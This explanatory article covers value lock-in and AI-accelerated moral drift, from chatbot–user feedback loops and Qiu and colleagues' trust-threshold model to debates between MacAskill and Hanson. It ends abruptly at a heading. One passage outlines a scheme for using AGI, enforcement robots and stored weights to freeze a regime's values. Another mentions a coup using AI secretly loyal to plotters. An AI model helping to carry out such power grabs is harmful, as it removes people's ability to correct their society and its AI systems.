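# Value Lock-in and AI-Accelerated Moral Drift

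## What are value lock-in and moral drift?

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values dominates a society and is so entrenched that evidence and argument no longer change it. Moral drift is change in a society's moral attitudes that does not come from reasons its members would endorse on reflection. Either can happen without computers, but artificial intelligence researchers now study both because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn moral attitudes from human writing and ratings. These models then discuss moral questions with a great many people, whose later writing and ratings help train the next models. Some researchers expect this cycle to entrench today's values, while others expect it to change them before anyone has thought the change through.

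### How a language model acquires values

A developer first pretrains a network to predict the next word in an enormous body of books, web pages and forum posts. The developer doesn't specify any values at this stage, but the text is full of them. A model that predicts well how people write about theft, divorce or slaughterhouses also reproduces many of the attitudes in that writing.

Post-training follows, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example questions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The developer then trains the model on preference data, which are judgments of which of two answers is better. This makes answers of the preferred kind more likely.

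Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied which of these two steps sets a model's values. (They use "value drift" to mean a change in a model during training, not moral drift in a society.) They put 550 value-laden questions on eleven topics to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at successive points in training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change happened early in fine-tuning. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of that rise came in the first 9% of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, became hardly more neutral and moved 15 points towards support.

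Preference training then changed the model's stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets mostly take the same stance, though one of the three training methods still moved answers on climate change 27 points towards support. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed in values, preference training could reshape the model's stances, and the results depended on the method.

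Their explanation for the neutral answers is that the new model probably picked up the habit from the WildChat conversations, which came from GPT-3.5, a model inclined to avoid taking sides. A stance can therefore pass from an old model to a new one even if no person argued for it.

A model's training data stop at a date called the data cutoff, but the world keeps changing while the developer tests, releases and runs the model. A model's lag is the average age of the values it reflects while in use. The lag grows until a model with a later cutoff replaces the old one, which can happen often. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists three successive versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 in the WildChat records, which span twelve months. The site that gathered the conversations usually switched versions some time after OpenAI released them, so people may start using a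 version later than its release date.

### Once round the feedback loop

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that four in five of the writers in a developer's training text treat meat as ordinary food, and one in five thinks it wrong to raise animals for slaughter. A chatbot trained on this text is asked "Is it wrong to eat meat?" by many users, and it calls eating meat a personal choice and adds a line about animal welfare. Some users who had no settled view adopt this framing, and a few who objected to eating meat soften their position. These people later write posts and reviews, and when they rate chatbot answers, they favour the personal-choice answer more often than before because it now sounds sensible to them. The developer trains the next model on these posts and ratings. That model gives the same answer with fewer qualifications, although nobody has learned anything new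 about animals or ethics in the meantime.

The step from chatbot to user has some experimental support. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations moved people's moral judgments in a chosen direction, and the shift was still there 14 days later. Two weeks is ample time to write a post or rate an answer, but it is much shorter than the usual gap between training rounds, so we don't yet know whether such shifts last long enough to matter at scale.

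Qiu and colleagues identify a double-counting error in the step from user back to model. Developers treat human ratings as independent evidence of what people value, although earlier models have already influenced the raters. Users treat the chatbot as an outside party. In the meat example, a user who hears "personal choice" takes it for a second opinion, when it is partly her own opinion and that of other users coming back to her. Each round counts the same opinions again, and in Qiu and colleagues' formal model, this leads to confident and lasting error when there is enough mutual trust.

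The same loop can hold attitudes in place or shift them, depending on the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot mostly repeats the majority view, the minority shrinks and attitudes to meat become fixed roughly where they were. If its answers lean slightly to one side of the average view, for instance because of its fine-tuning examples, each round may move users a little further in that direction, whether towards vegetarianism or away from it.

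### Defining lock-in

Writers disagree mostly about how permanent lock-in has to be. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses it in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *What is lock-in*, a comparison of definitions on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases him as meaning that one ideology or value system, or a set of them, takes control of a region or the whole world and persists for an extremely long time. The *Value lock-in* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, is stricter, requiring that nobody can ever again alter the values that will shape the far future of life from Earth. Qiu and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a belief is locked in when it holds a dominant and persistent position while the alternatives dwindle. This could be true of one opinion in one community.

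MacAskill has since found the word awkward. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he observes that "cannot be altered" leaves out the central case of rulers who could change their minds, and society with them, but never do. Requiring society to stay the same is no better, since a society might be confined to a narrow range of paths and still move along them, as in an endless cycle of boom and bust. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that is based on uncertainty. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will leave it. Nobody can say exactly how much smaller the set must be, and MacAskill accepts that lock-in shades into weaker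 forms of lasting influence.

For the AI debate, the important element is resistance to evidence and argument. A value that lasts for centuries because each generation examines it and finds it sound is stable but not locked in. The difference would show if someone made a good argument against the value. Rulers who could change course but would ignore any such argument count as locked in on this test, so it covers MacAskill's central case. Dominance also matters. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reproduces a passage in which he argues that once everyone shares the same values, little is left that could push those values to change.

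### Defining drift and progress

Drift is harder to detect because it is defined by what people *would* endorse if they reflected, and mostly they have not done so. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot use, includes guidelines for reviewing conversations. Reviewers look for users who come back and report that values they took from the chatbot "didn't sit right", clash with their own experience, or have left them alienated from decisions they made. Moral confusion alone does not count, nor does regret that a user attributes to another source. Such reports are a sensible sign of change that people do not endorse on reflection, but they come only from users who notice and complain, so this method misses anyone who has fully absorbed an unexamined view.

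Training data raise the same difficulty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes "legitimate" changes in a person's moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might do better to ignore. If someone's answers shift gradually, she may be working out what she thinks, in which case the later answers deserve more weight, or the shift may have a worse cause. A developer who wants to track considered change cannot tell which from the answers alone and needs to know how the shift came about.

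The economist Robin Hanson (2024) shares part of this worry. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, he holds that the rapid change in today's cultural norms is mostly not driven by reason. But *Our Big Oops* defines cultural drift as movement away from behaviour that helps a culture survive, whether by random steps or by a predictable slide back towards human nature. His leading example is falling fertility. A norm that people have thought through carefully can therefore still be drift in Hanson's sense if the culture that holds it dies out, whereas moral drift as defined above depends only on the reasons for a change.

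Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs or practices. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang et al., 2024), a project that trains AI systems on historical text, uses nearly the same definition and the usual example, the abolition of slavery. *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, a post on a political philosophy blog, calls abolition the favourite example of philosophers who write on the subject, because even people who doubt that moral progress exists accept that abolition would be an instance if anything were. The example also shows why present-day ratings are a risky standard. Preference data carry the moral blind spots of the people who supply them, so a chatbot trained on slaveholders' ratings would presumably have defended slavery. People disagree about what makes a change an improvement, and *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden et al., 2021) surveys the rival criteria.

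### Four properties of a moral change

Arguments about how AI changes values often conflate four properties that can vary independently. The first is speed, or how quickly attitudes change. The second is direction, or which way attitudes move, and so whether the result is better or worse. The third is whether people change their attitudes because of evidence and arguments they would stand by on reflection. The fourth is reversibility, or whether later evidence and argument could undo the change.

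Moral change can be for the better even when better moral reasoning didn't cause it. Violence and murder in Europe, for example, have fallen sharply since about 1450. Sauer and colleagues, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, attribute the fall largely to early modern states becoming better at keeping the peace, rather than to people coming to disapprove more of killing. On a broad conception of moral progress, the fall still counts, because any morally desirable change does. Buchanan and Powell's narrower view, set out in *What Is Moral Progress?*, reserves the full sense of the term for changes that improve people's moral capacities or come about through their use. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) offer a comparison that supports the narrow view. An architect who alters a design at random and happens to improve it has not made progress in designing the house.

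Reasons can also be only part of what drives a moral change. Hermann, in *The dynamics of moral progress*, considers whether new moral insight or changed social and economic conditions drove developments such as abolition, and concludes that changes in belief and institutions are deeply intertwined. Whether a change counts as fast depends on the timescale. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, notes that slavery was "the perennial institution" for millennia. Abolition was quick compared with that period but slow compared with one human life.

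Speed and reasons can combine in any way, as the table shows. The slow cases come from Sauer and colleagues, and the fast ones are invented.

| | Reasons do little of the work | Reasons do much of the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Killing becomes rarer in Europe over centuries, largely because states keep the peace | People gradually recognise that sex or ethnicity cannot justify unequal moral standing |
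| **Fast** | Within two years a country changes its mind about meat because a popular chatbot has begun to phrase its answers differently | Within two years a country bans a farming method, after new evidence of animal pain and a thorough public debate |

The right-hand entry for slow change is the most open to challenge, since a critic may say that self-interest or prosperity contributed more to the change than argument did. For the table's purposes, the combination only has to be possible.

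Neither lock-in nor drift is defined by its speed, although people who fear drift usually talk about how fast it happens. Speed matters indirectly, because faster change makes reflection less likely, though still possible. A change that takes two years may be over before opponents have responded or people have lived with the consequences, whereas a change that takes forty years leaves time for both.

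### Why the two are not opposites

Moral drift concerns how a society came by its attitudes, while value lock-in concerns whether it can still change them. They are not opposite ends of a scale, and the same society can experience both, one after the other.

MacAskill's own comparisons also describe change that eventually stops. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes his comparison of society to hot glass, which is easy to shape until it cools and sets, whether the result is beautiful or deformed. It also quotes his phrase for the historical pattern, "early plasticity, later rigidity". In the Forethought essay, he uses a roulette wheel as the comparison. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a single slot. If values change this way, a long history of moral change doesn't guarantee that change will continue.

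A simulation in the lock-in paper by Qiu and colleagues produced a pattern that resembles drift followed by lock-in. A hundred simulated people, each played by a language model, repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was a summary of their own beliefs. On one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started out balanced around the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds they had clustered tightly near 0.9. No new facts had entered, so the movement looks like drift. The resemblance to lock-in is weaker, because the researchers did not present the settled group with contrary evidence to test whether its opinion was entrenched.

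Attitudes to meat could go the same way. One post that the EA Forum files under value lock-in links to an article warning that factory farming may last forever unless people end it soon. A society might well slide into accepting factory farms out of habit and then lose the ability to reconsider. It might equally slide into vegetarianism because of a bias in its chatbots, and be just as unable to reconsider. A convinced vegetarian would welcome the second outcome but still have grounds for alarm, since a slightly different bias could have fixed the opposite view just as firmly.

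## Why do some people fear frozen values and others fear fast change?

People who fear frozen values usually believe that present morality contains serious mistakes, which lock-in would preserve. People who fear fast change doubt that whatever replaces present morality would be any better, or that people today would recognise it as their own. Neither argument depends on AI, but AI raises the stakes of both by making values easier to preserve and easier to change.

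### Why present morality probably contains serious mistakes

*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives two arguments that liberal Western societies are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), large in scale, and the shared responsibility of many members of society.

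The inductive argument starts from the fact that almost every society we know of has oppressed people on irrelevant grounds, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners. Williams suspects that many of those involved sincerely thought they were acting well. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. They had made real progress but could not see how much remained, and Williams thinks we are in much the same position. He adds that a generation free of serious moral error would probably have been raised by one that made very few mistakes, but his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

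Williams's argument judges the past by the very values whose reliability is in question, but this weakens it less than it seems to. If our values are wrong, Williams already has his conclusion, and if they are right, then nearly every earlier society was wrong, which is the evidence his induction needs. An objector needs a reason to think the present is exceptional, an assumption Williams calls naive. He does assume moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which a whole society can get wrong. Someone who rejects realism won't accept the argument in this form, but might still worry about practices that people would disown if they knew more.

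The disjunctive argument is that a society can go wrong in so many ways that it has probably gone wrong in at least one. Suppose we are 95% confident in each of fifteen independent claims, for example that the American imprisonment rate is not catastrophically wrong. The probability that all fifteen are true is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%, so at least one is probably false. A society can also err in opposite directions. If fetuses have a full right to life, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as humans and the wrong of killing is proportional to consciousness, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is a wrong on the same scale. If neither fetuses nor animals matter, the culture may be pressing about a million women a year to accept the burdens of an accidental pregnancy for no good reason.

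Williams considers 46% a conservative estimate of the chance that we are making no mistake, partly because many possible mistakes exclude one another, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen possible mistakes excluded one another, the probability of at least one would rise from 54% to 75%. But moral errors may also cluster, because how well a society reasons about ethics could determine whether it gets nearly everything right or many things wrong. Clustering would make it less likely that we are making any mistake, but our situation would be worse if we are.

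We can't guard against each possible mistake separately, because a country may be fighting too many wars or too few. Williams therefore wants a society that can discover its errors quickly and is flexible enough to correct them. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 but the states did not ratify. It would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and prevented any later amendment on the matter. He argues that even supporters of slavery should have recognised that they might be wrong. Value lock-in would prevent correction in the same way, but on every moral question at once.

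### How AI could hold values in place

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* treats the danger of value lock-in as one of the most important facts about the present. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a magazine article on the book, lists events that MacAskill thinks might lock values in, including a world government, the settlement of space under the first settlers' rules, and the rise of a dominant artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) that follows fixed rules. In a passage that Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes, MacAskill writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for open-minded and exploratory values, but that it would be better still to remove the risk altogether.

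Rulers have often tried to fix a society's values, with mixed results. MacAskill's Forethought essay repeats some of the book's examples. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Mary's policy failed because of limits that every ruler has faced so far: rulers die, they can't choose their successors' values precisely, and the institutions they leave behind don't reliably pursue their aims.

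*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, explains how AI could remove these limits. MacAskill summarises the argument for the simplest case, in which a single dominant power wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely:

1. The power builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives this AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by designing all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
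3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As later AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still pursue the original goal.

No past institution could take the fourth step. MacAskill compares it to a Supreme Court summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Even without a world power, a single country could use the scheme at home, and two countries could bind themselves to a permanent treaty if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

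A regime also has to survive shocks from outside its own institutions, and MacAskill expects advanced technology to make these rarer. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes and manage natural disasters. New inventions would stop disrupting a society that had already discovered nearly everything. Foreign rivals would matter less if one power dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another.

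In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of the book, Hanson replies that immortality does not imply stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values change greatly. Software can be copied forever, but in practice it rots. Reloading a stored copy of the original AGI answers part of this objection, because firms change as staff come and go, while the copy does not age. But reloading does not help if the original AGI had the wrong goal, and the copy may have no clear answer to a case its designers never imagined.

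Hanson also objects that the feared outcome requires one power to take over the world. He thinks the only scenario that comes close is a single AI system rapidly becoming far more capable than everyone else combined, which he finds unlikely. MacAskill (2025) has since argued in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a regime would not need permanent control from the start, an idea he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who can secure their position for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then forty. His example begins with a world government, however, so it makes permanence more plausible without showing how one group gains power. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, considers one route, a coup using AI systems secretly loyal to the plotters. The post describes the threat as convincing but acknowledges that there is little empirical work on it.

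MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. This variance is roughly how much is still undecided about how well things will go. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. He bases this on his own judgment rather than a model.

Lock-in might not require a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and people with better views replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, the power to choose the preferences of our children, or of the AI systems that may come to outnumber us, could end moral progress, because each generation would pass on the norms it happened to hold.

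### Machines that copy today's norms

*Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* (Kenward and Sinclair, 2021) argues that ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to lock in present norms. Engineers who build a system that makes or advises on moral decisions have to give it some values. Widely shared principles such as human rights are too general to settle, for example, whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian. People tend to trust systems that judge as they do, so companies have a commercial reason to copy their users' existing values.

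Users come to rely on the system, much as pilots do on autopilots, and question its decisions less. Moral progress has depended on minorities who won over the majority by argument, example and personal sacrifice. Someone who takes moral questions to a machine hears less from such people. Kenward and Sinclair compare the likely result to English employment law, which still contains rules from the era of master and servant law. Later law builds on those rules, and people find reasons to defend what already exists.

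Kenward and Sinclair doubt that building machines with more progressive values would solve the problem. They argue that a small group of engineers has no right to choose a society's next morality. They also expect users to resist. People often resent those who seem to claim moral superiority and discount the views of outsiders, and a moralising machine could provoke both reactions. They knew of no research that tested this on machines. More recent evidence suggests that people can be persuaded, since brief chatbot conversations have shifted their moral judgments in a chosen direction. If that holds outside experiments, machines need not preserve the status quo, and their effect will depend largely on the values that developers give them.

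Kenward and Sinclair's example is climate change. In surveys, most Europeans say they care a great deal about the environment, but their behaviour falls well short of what the crisis requires. A machine that learned its values from behaviour might approve of small gestures and leave its users feeling they had done enough. Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that few machines were making moral decisions when they wrote, and do not estimate the size of the risk.

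### Entrenchment that most people welcome

Hardly anyone wants every moral question to stay open. Most people are glad that bans on slavery and protections for basic rights are hard to repeal. MacAskill accepts this, and he uses the term "lock-in paradox" for the idea that a society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. For example, he considers certain forms of free speech crucial because better ideas need a way to spread. He also sees why it can look reckless not to entrench one's values when a fascist regime might one day take over, but a fascist could use the same reasoning to entrench fascism.

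The paradox is awkward for Williams, who recommends that legislatures add sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived with it renew it. A country that applied this rule to abolition would have to vote on slavery every few decades.

Williams could answer that a society can make a law hard to repeal and still listen to arguments against it. Where the constitution forbids slavery, people can still debate the ban, and those it protects can take part. The Corwin Amendment would have prevented correction, and the people with the most reason to object would have remained enslaved. This suggests that a society should entrench the rules that help it notice and correct mistakes. But whoever chooses those rules may have the blind spots that Williams describes. A charter of rights written today might leave out animals, for instance, and later generations might regard that as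 its worst failing.

MacAskill's ideal is the long reflection, a stable period, perhaps lasting many centuries, in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good society would be before it does anything irreversible. Hanson thinks this could cause the lock-in it is meant to prevent, because an authority strong enough to protect the reflection and limit competition between nations would also be strong enough to freeze values. He suspects that many people would like values to be frozen, because they believe they already know the best ones and fear that those would lose an open competition.

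### Hanson's case against unguided change

Hanson himself fears change that nothing corrects. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, begins with the biological claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. On this view, groups could adopt harmful customs without endangering humanity as a whole, because there were many other groups, and cultures that served their members badly tended to die out. The process was often brutal, since much of the selection happened through famine and war.

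In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that modern societies have lost all three conditions that made this work. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national cultures and then to a single dominant culture shared by the world's elites, leaving far less variety to select from. The economy changes much faster, now doubling in less than twenty years, and so do norms, because people admire activists who push for large cultural changes with little connection to survival. Health, wealth and peace have weakened selection so much that cultures hardly ever die. Differences in birth rates still favour some cultures over others, but they take centuries to have much effect.

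Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on his view, adds mental illness, drug addiction and loneliness as possible symptoms. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson starts from the more familiar experience of reaching old age and finding that even your culture's deepest values seem to have changed. These observations fit his account but don't rule out others. Contraception and the cost of raising children could also explain low birth rates. And a society that recognises the problem might solve it through policy instead of waiting for cultural selection.

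Many readers will also reject adaptiveness as a moral test. Rome kept slaves for centuries and flourished by many evolutionary standards. MacAskill argues in his book that higher fertility or faster growth does not make one society morally better than another. Hanson's argument is stronger as a warning about survival. If a culture with admirable values has too few children and wins no converts, those values disappear with it.

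MacAskill wants more cultural and political diversity, and Hanson endorses his call for political and institutional experiments, but they disagree about how a society should choose among the results. MacAskill relies on reason, reflection and empathy, and wants to restrain competition so that military strength does not decide which values win. Hanson doubts that deliberation has caused much moral change and expects central restraint to make the world's values converge sooner. Evidence about what caused past moral changes would bear directly on this dispute.

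### Could values become unrecognisable under well-behaved AI?

Contributors to AI safety forums describe another way for change to go wrong, in which nobody seizes power and developers succeed in building very capable AI that gives people what they want. That AI would also make human wants much easier to alter, through tailored persuasion, new drugs, brain implants and eventually genetic engineering, and it would then serve the new wants. One contributor compares this to a self-driving car that steers wherever a weather vane on its bonnet points. The wind from the car's own motion helps to turn the vane, so the passengers could end up almost anywhere.

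People alive at the time could support each step in such a process. Suppose that each generation endorses a revision that keeps 97% of the values it inherited, and that no later generation restores a lost value. After a hundred revisions, less than 5% of the original values remain. A society can therefore approve every change and still end up with values its founders would have rejected. This is a problem for any definition of moral drift that relies on endorsement, including the one used here, because whether drift has occurred depends on whose reflection counts. The last generation sees the changes as improvements, even though they removed nearly everything the first generation cared about.

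Some forum members reply that a highly capable AI would foresee this and refuse to go along with whatever people currently want. But to refuse, it would have to favour the values of some earlier generation, which is close to lock-in. Another suggestion is to fix only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, and let their views about how to achieve them change with the evidence. A person who values everyone's happiness but thinks one group less than human could then drop the prejudice and still value everyone's happiness. But people rarely know which of their values are terminal. Someone may prize hard work for its own sake, for the security it brings, or for both. An AI that wrongly treated it as terminal would preserve a value the person held only as a means to security.

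### How much past change did anyone endorse?

Over the last few centuries, new kinds of work, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and the decline of religion have changed what people care about, and few of those affected chose the change. One participant in a forum exchange about AI and value change finds it plausible that these developments caused more unendorsed change in values than AI will. They see no principled reason to think that the earlier changes were good on balance but that changes from AI will be bad. They accept that AI may transform how people deal with one another more than past technologies did, but think an AI that shares human goals would at least try to limit the disruption. In their view, the main loss is a missed opportunity for people to let their values develop in whatever way they would most endorse.

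This comparison is a good reason not to treat all unendorsed change as a disaster. It gives us less reason to feel reassured, because we judge the results of past changes by values that those changes helped to form. People who went to school mostly approve of how schooling changed their society's outlook, and people who grow up with chatbots may approve just as much of how chatbots changed theirs. Hanson would reject the comparison's optimism anyway, since he thinks much of the cultural change of the last century or more has been harmful.

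Compulsory schooling reached different countries decades apart and in different forms, so people could compare places that had it with places that did not. If most of the world consults a handful of similar AI models, attitudes might instead shift almost everywhere at once, leaving few unaffected societies for comparison.

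## Does feedback between chatbots and their users freeze opinion?

Feedback between a chatbot and its users can freeze opinion in theory, but the evidence that it does so in practice is weak. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, the most direct study of the question, Qiu and colleagues modelled the loop mathematically, simulated it with language models, and searched a year of real ChatGPT conversations for signs of it. They derived an exact condition under which a group stops learning from new evidence. The simulated groups settled on a single opinion, though not always the one they started with, and the real conversations gave mixed results.

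### How double counting stops a group learning

In the model, one AI and N−1 people estimate an unknown number, such as the temperature of a lake, rather than answer a moral question. In every round, each participant takes a new measurement, which is correct on average but contains random error. Each keeps a private belief, which is the average of their own measurements, and a combined belief that also includes what others have told them. Participants share only their combined beliefs.

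Beliefs differ in precision, a statistical measure of confidence. A belief based on thirty measurements has thirty times the precision of a belief based on one. To merge two beliefs based on separate evidence, one averages them, weighted by precision, and adds the precisions. If a woman's ten measurements average 14 degrees, and someone with thirty measurements tells her "16 degrees", she should believe 15.5 degrees with a precision of forty. This is correct only if the thirty measurements don't include her ten.

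Qiu and colleagues record how much each listener trusts each speaker in a trust matrix, a square table with an entry for each listener and speaker. An entry of 0 means that the listener ignores the speaker, and an entry of 1 means that she accepts the speaker's stated precision in full. With an entry of 0.1, she treats a report based on thirty measurements as if it were based on three. In the human–AI case, the AI's trust in each person is λ1, which represents how strongly preference data shape the model, and each person's trust in the AI is λ2. The entries between users are 0 because the users never talk to each other.

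The double counting described earlier happens when the AI merges everyone's combined beliefs and broadcasts the result. Each person's own report is part of that broadcast, so her precision rises by more than it should. In the next round, the AI adds in her inflated confidence.

Whether the error grows depends on how much of a rise in the AI's confidence comes back to it through its users. Suppose the AI's precision rises by one unit. Each of the N−1 people then raises her own precision by λ2, and when the AI updates on all their beliefs, its precision rises by a further (N−1)λ1λ2. If this product is below 1, the increases shrink each round and die away, but if it is above 1, they get larger and confidence grows exponentially. In that case, because genuine evidence still arrives at a steady rate, new measurements soon count for almost nothing, and the group keeps whatever beliefs it formed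 early on.

The threshold for lock-in is therefore (N−1)λ1λ2 = 1. For other patterns of trust, the general condition is that the spectral radius of the trust matrix, roughly the factor by which confidence multiplies each round, exceeds 1. In the human–AI case it is the square root of (N−1)λ1λ2, since an echo takes two rounds to return. (The theorem as printed refers to the private beliefs, but these approach the truth whatever the level of trust. The proof concerns the combined beliefs.)

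Qiu and colleagues argue that the condition is easy to meet, and give the example of 101 participants with trust levels of 0.1. But 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 is exactly 1, and lock-in occurs only above 1, so trust must be slightly higher than 0.1. The table shows the results of their update rules just below, at and just above this threshold. It expresses a person's confidence as the number of measurements that would justify that confidence.

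| Trust on both sides | (N−1)λ1λ2 | Confidence after 100 rounds | Confidence after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | about 520 | about 5,700 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 2,800 | 275,500 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | about 830,000 | about 10^43 |

For comparison, the 101 participants together make 10,100 measurements in 100 rounds and 101,000 in 1,000 rounds. At 0.09 the loop is useful, because each person benefits from everyone's measurements and, if anything, underestimates how accurate her estimate has become. At 0.10 beliefs still approach the truth, but people eventually become more confident than all the evidence justifies. At 0.11 a person is as confident after 100 rounds as if she had seen about eighty times the evidence that exists. Qiu and colleagues also simulated the model fifteen times at each of three settings. The groups found the true value when the product was 0.9, but every group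 settled on a wrong value when it was 1.1.

A wrong value can still be close to the truth. With trust at 0.11, each round's measurements count for about 9% less than those of the round before, so the frozen belief is close to the group's average over roughly the first twenty rounds. Averaging so many measurements removes most of the random error, and the frozen belief typically misses the truth by 2 or 3% of the typical error in a single measurement. The worse problem is that the group can no longer respond to evidence. This would matter a great deal if the early measurements all erred in the same direction, which cannot happen in the model, or if the true value later changed.

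### How much depends on the assumptions

The threshold is easier to cross with more users. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 on each side would be enough. Qiu and colleagues add in a footnote that lock-in isn't automatic for large groups, because people trust large groups less. They write that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

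The formula's assumption that the AI becomes more confident with every extra person it learns from is also open to doubt. If training instead works more like averaging, so that each of the N−1 people gets a weight of 1/(N−1), the product shrinks to λ2 regardless of the number of users. Lock-in would then require people to trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. Some people may do so on some questions, but this is a much stronger condition than trust of 0.1. The study did not measure λ1 or λ2 for a real chatbot, so we can't use the formula to tell which side of the threshold we are on.

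Qiu and colleagues expect personalised chatbots to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But by their formula, a single user and her chatbot reach the lock-in threshold only if λ1λ2 exceeds 1, where λ1 and λ2 measure how much each trusts the other relative to itself. At least one of them must therefore trust the other more than itself. If both values are 0.1, the product is only 0.01.

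The model also assumes that there is a true value to find, and in ethics it is not obvious what would count as a measurement. A moral realist might say that visiting a slaughterhouse gives a person fallible evidence about how we should treat animals. But errors in moral judgment are often shared. If nearly everyone in ancient Rome misjudged slavery in the same direction, even pooling their judgments perfectly would have given the wrong answer. The loop would do its harm later, by making the group ignore people who had begun to see the mistake.

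Someone who rejects moral realism can't call the settled belief false, but can still object to how people became so sure of it. If a user would be less sure of her view after learning how much of the apparent agreement came from the feedback loop, her confidence would not withstand reflection, whether or not there are moral facts.

The loop could also break if users discounted a chatbot's agreement with them, or if developers gave less weight to ratings from people who already rely heavily on earlier models. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data could also counteract the loop, but leave open how these would interact with it. They also extend the model to let trust differ between people and change slowly over time. Lock-in still follows, provided that trust across the whole group stays above the threshold, so the result does not cover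 a society that stops trusting its chatbots.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that users never talk to one another. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drops it. In the paper's model, each person starts with one piece of information and then repeatedly averages what she hears from her social contacts and from an AI, which itself averages the beliefs of the population. The weights in her average add up to one, and nobody keeps track of confidence, so runaway confidence can't arise. The group always reaches a consensus, and the question is how far that consensus lies from the simple average of what people knew at the start.

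In this model an AI can make the consensus better or worse. Suppose two-thirds of a society belong to one group and the rest to another, and people mostly listen to their own group. If the larger group's beliefs get more than 80% of the weight in the AI's training, the AI moves the consensus further from the benchmark, and the damage increases with segregation. Giving the smaller group extra weight can help, but only when segregation is moderate and people don't rely on the AI too much. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider several specialised AIs, each learning from the people who know its topic best. On every topic, these make learning better than it would be with no AI, and replacing them with a single general AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

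A model with social networks can also have a threshold. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) analyses AI systems that retrain on information circulating among people who also influence one another. When this feedback loop is strong enough, small errors grow and collective knowledge deteriorates, even if nobody is malicious or irrational. Self-amplifying error therefore doesn't require isolated users. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the group stops responding to evidence because its confidence grows exponentially, which can happen only if people add up reports without limit. Acemoglu and colleagues' averaging rule excludes such growth.

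### A hundred simulated people

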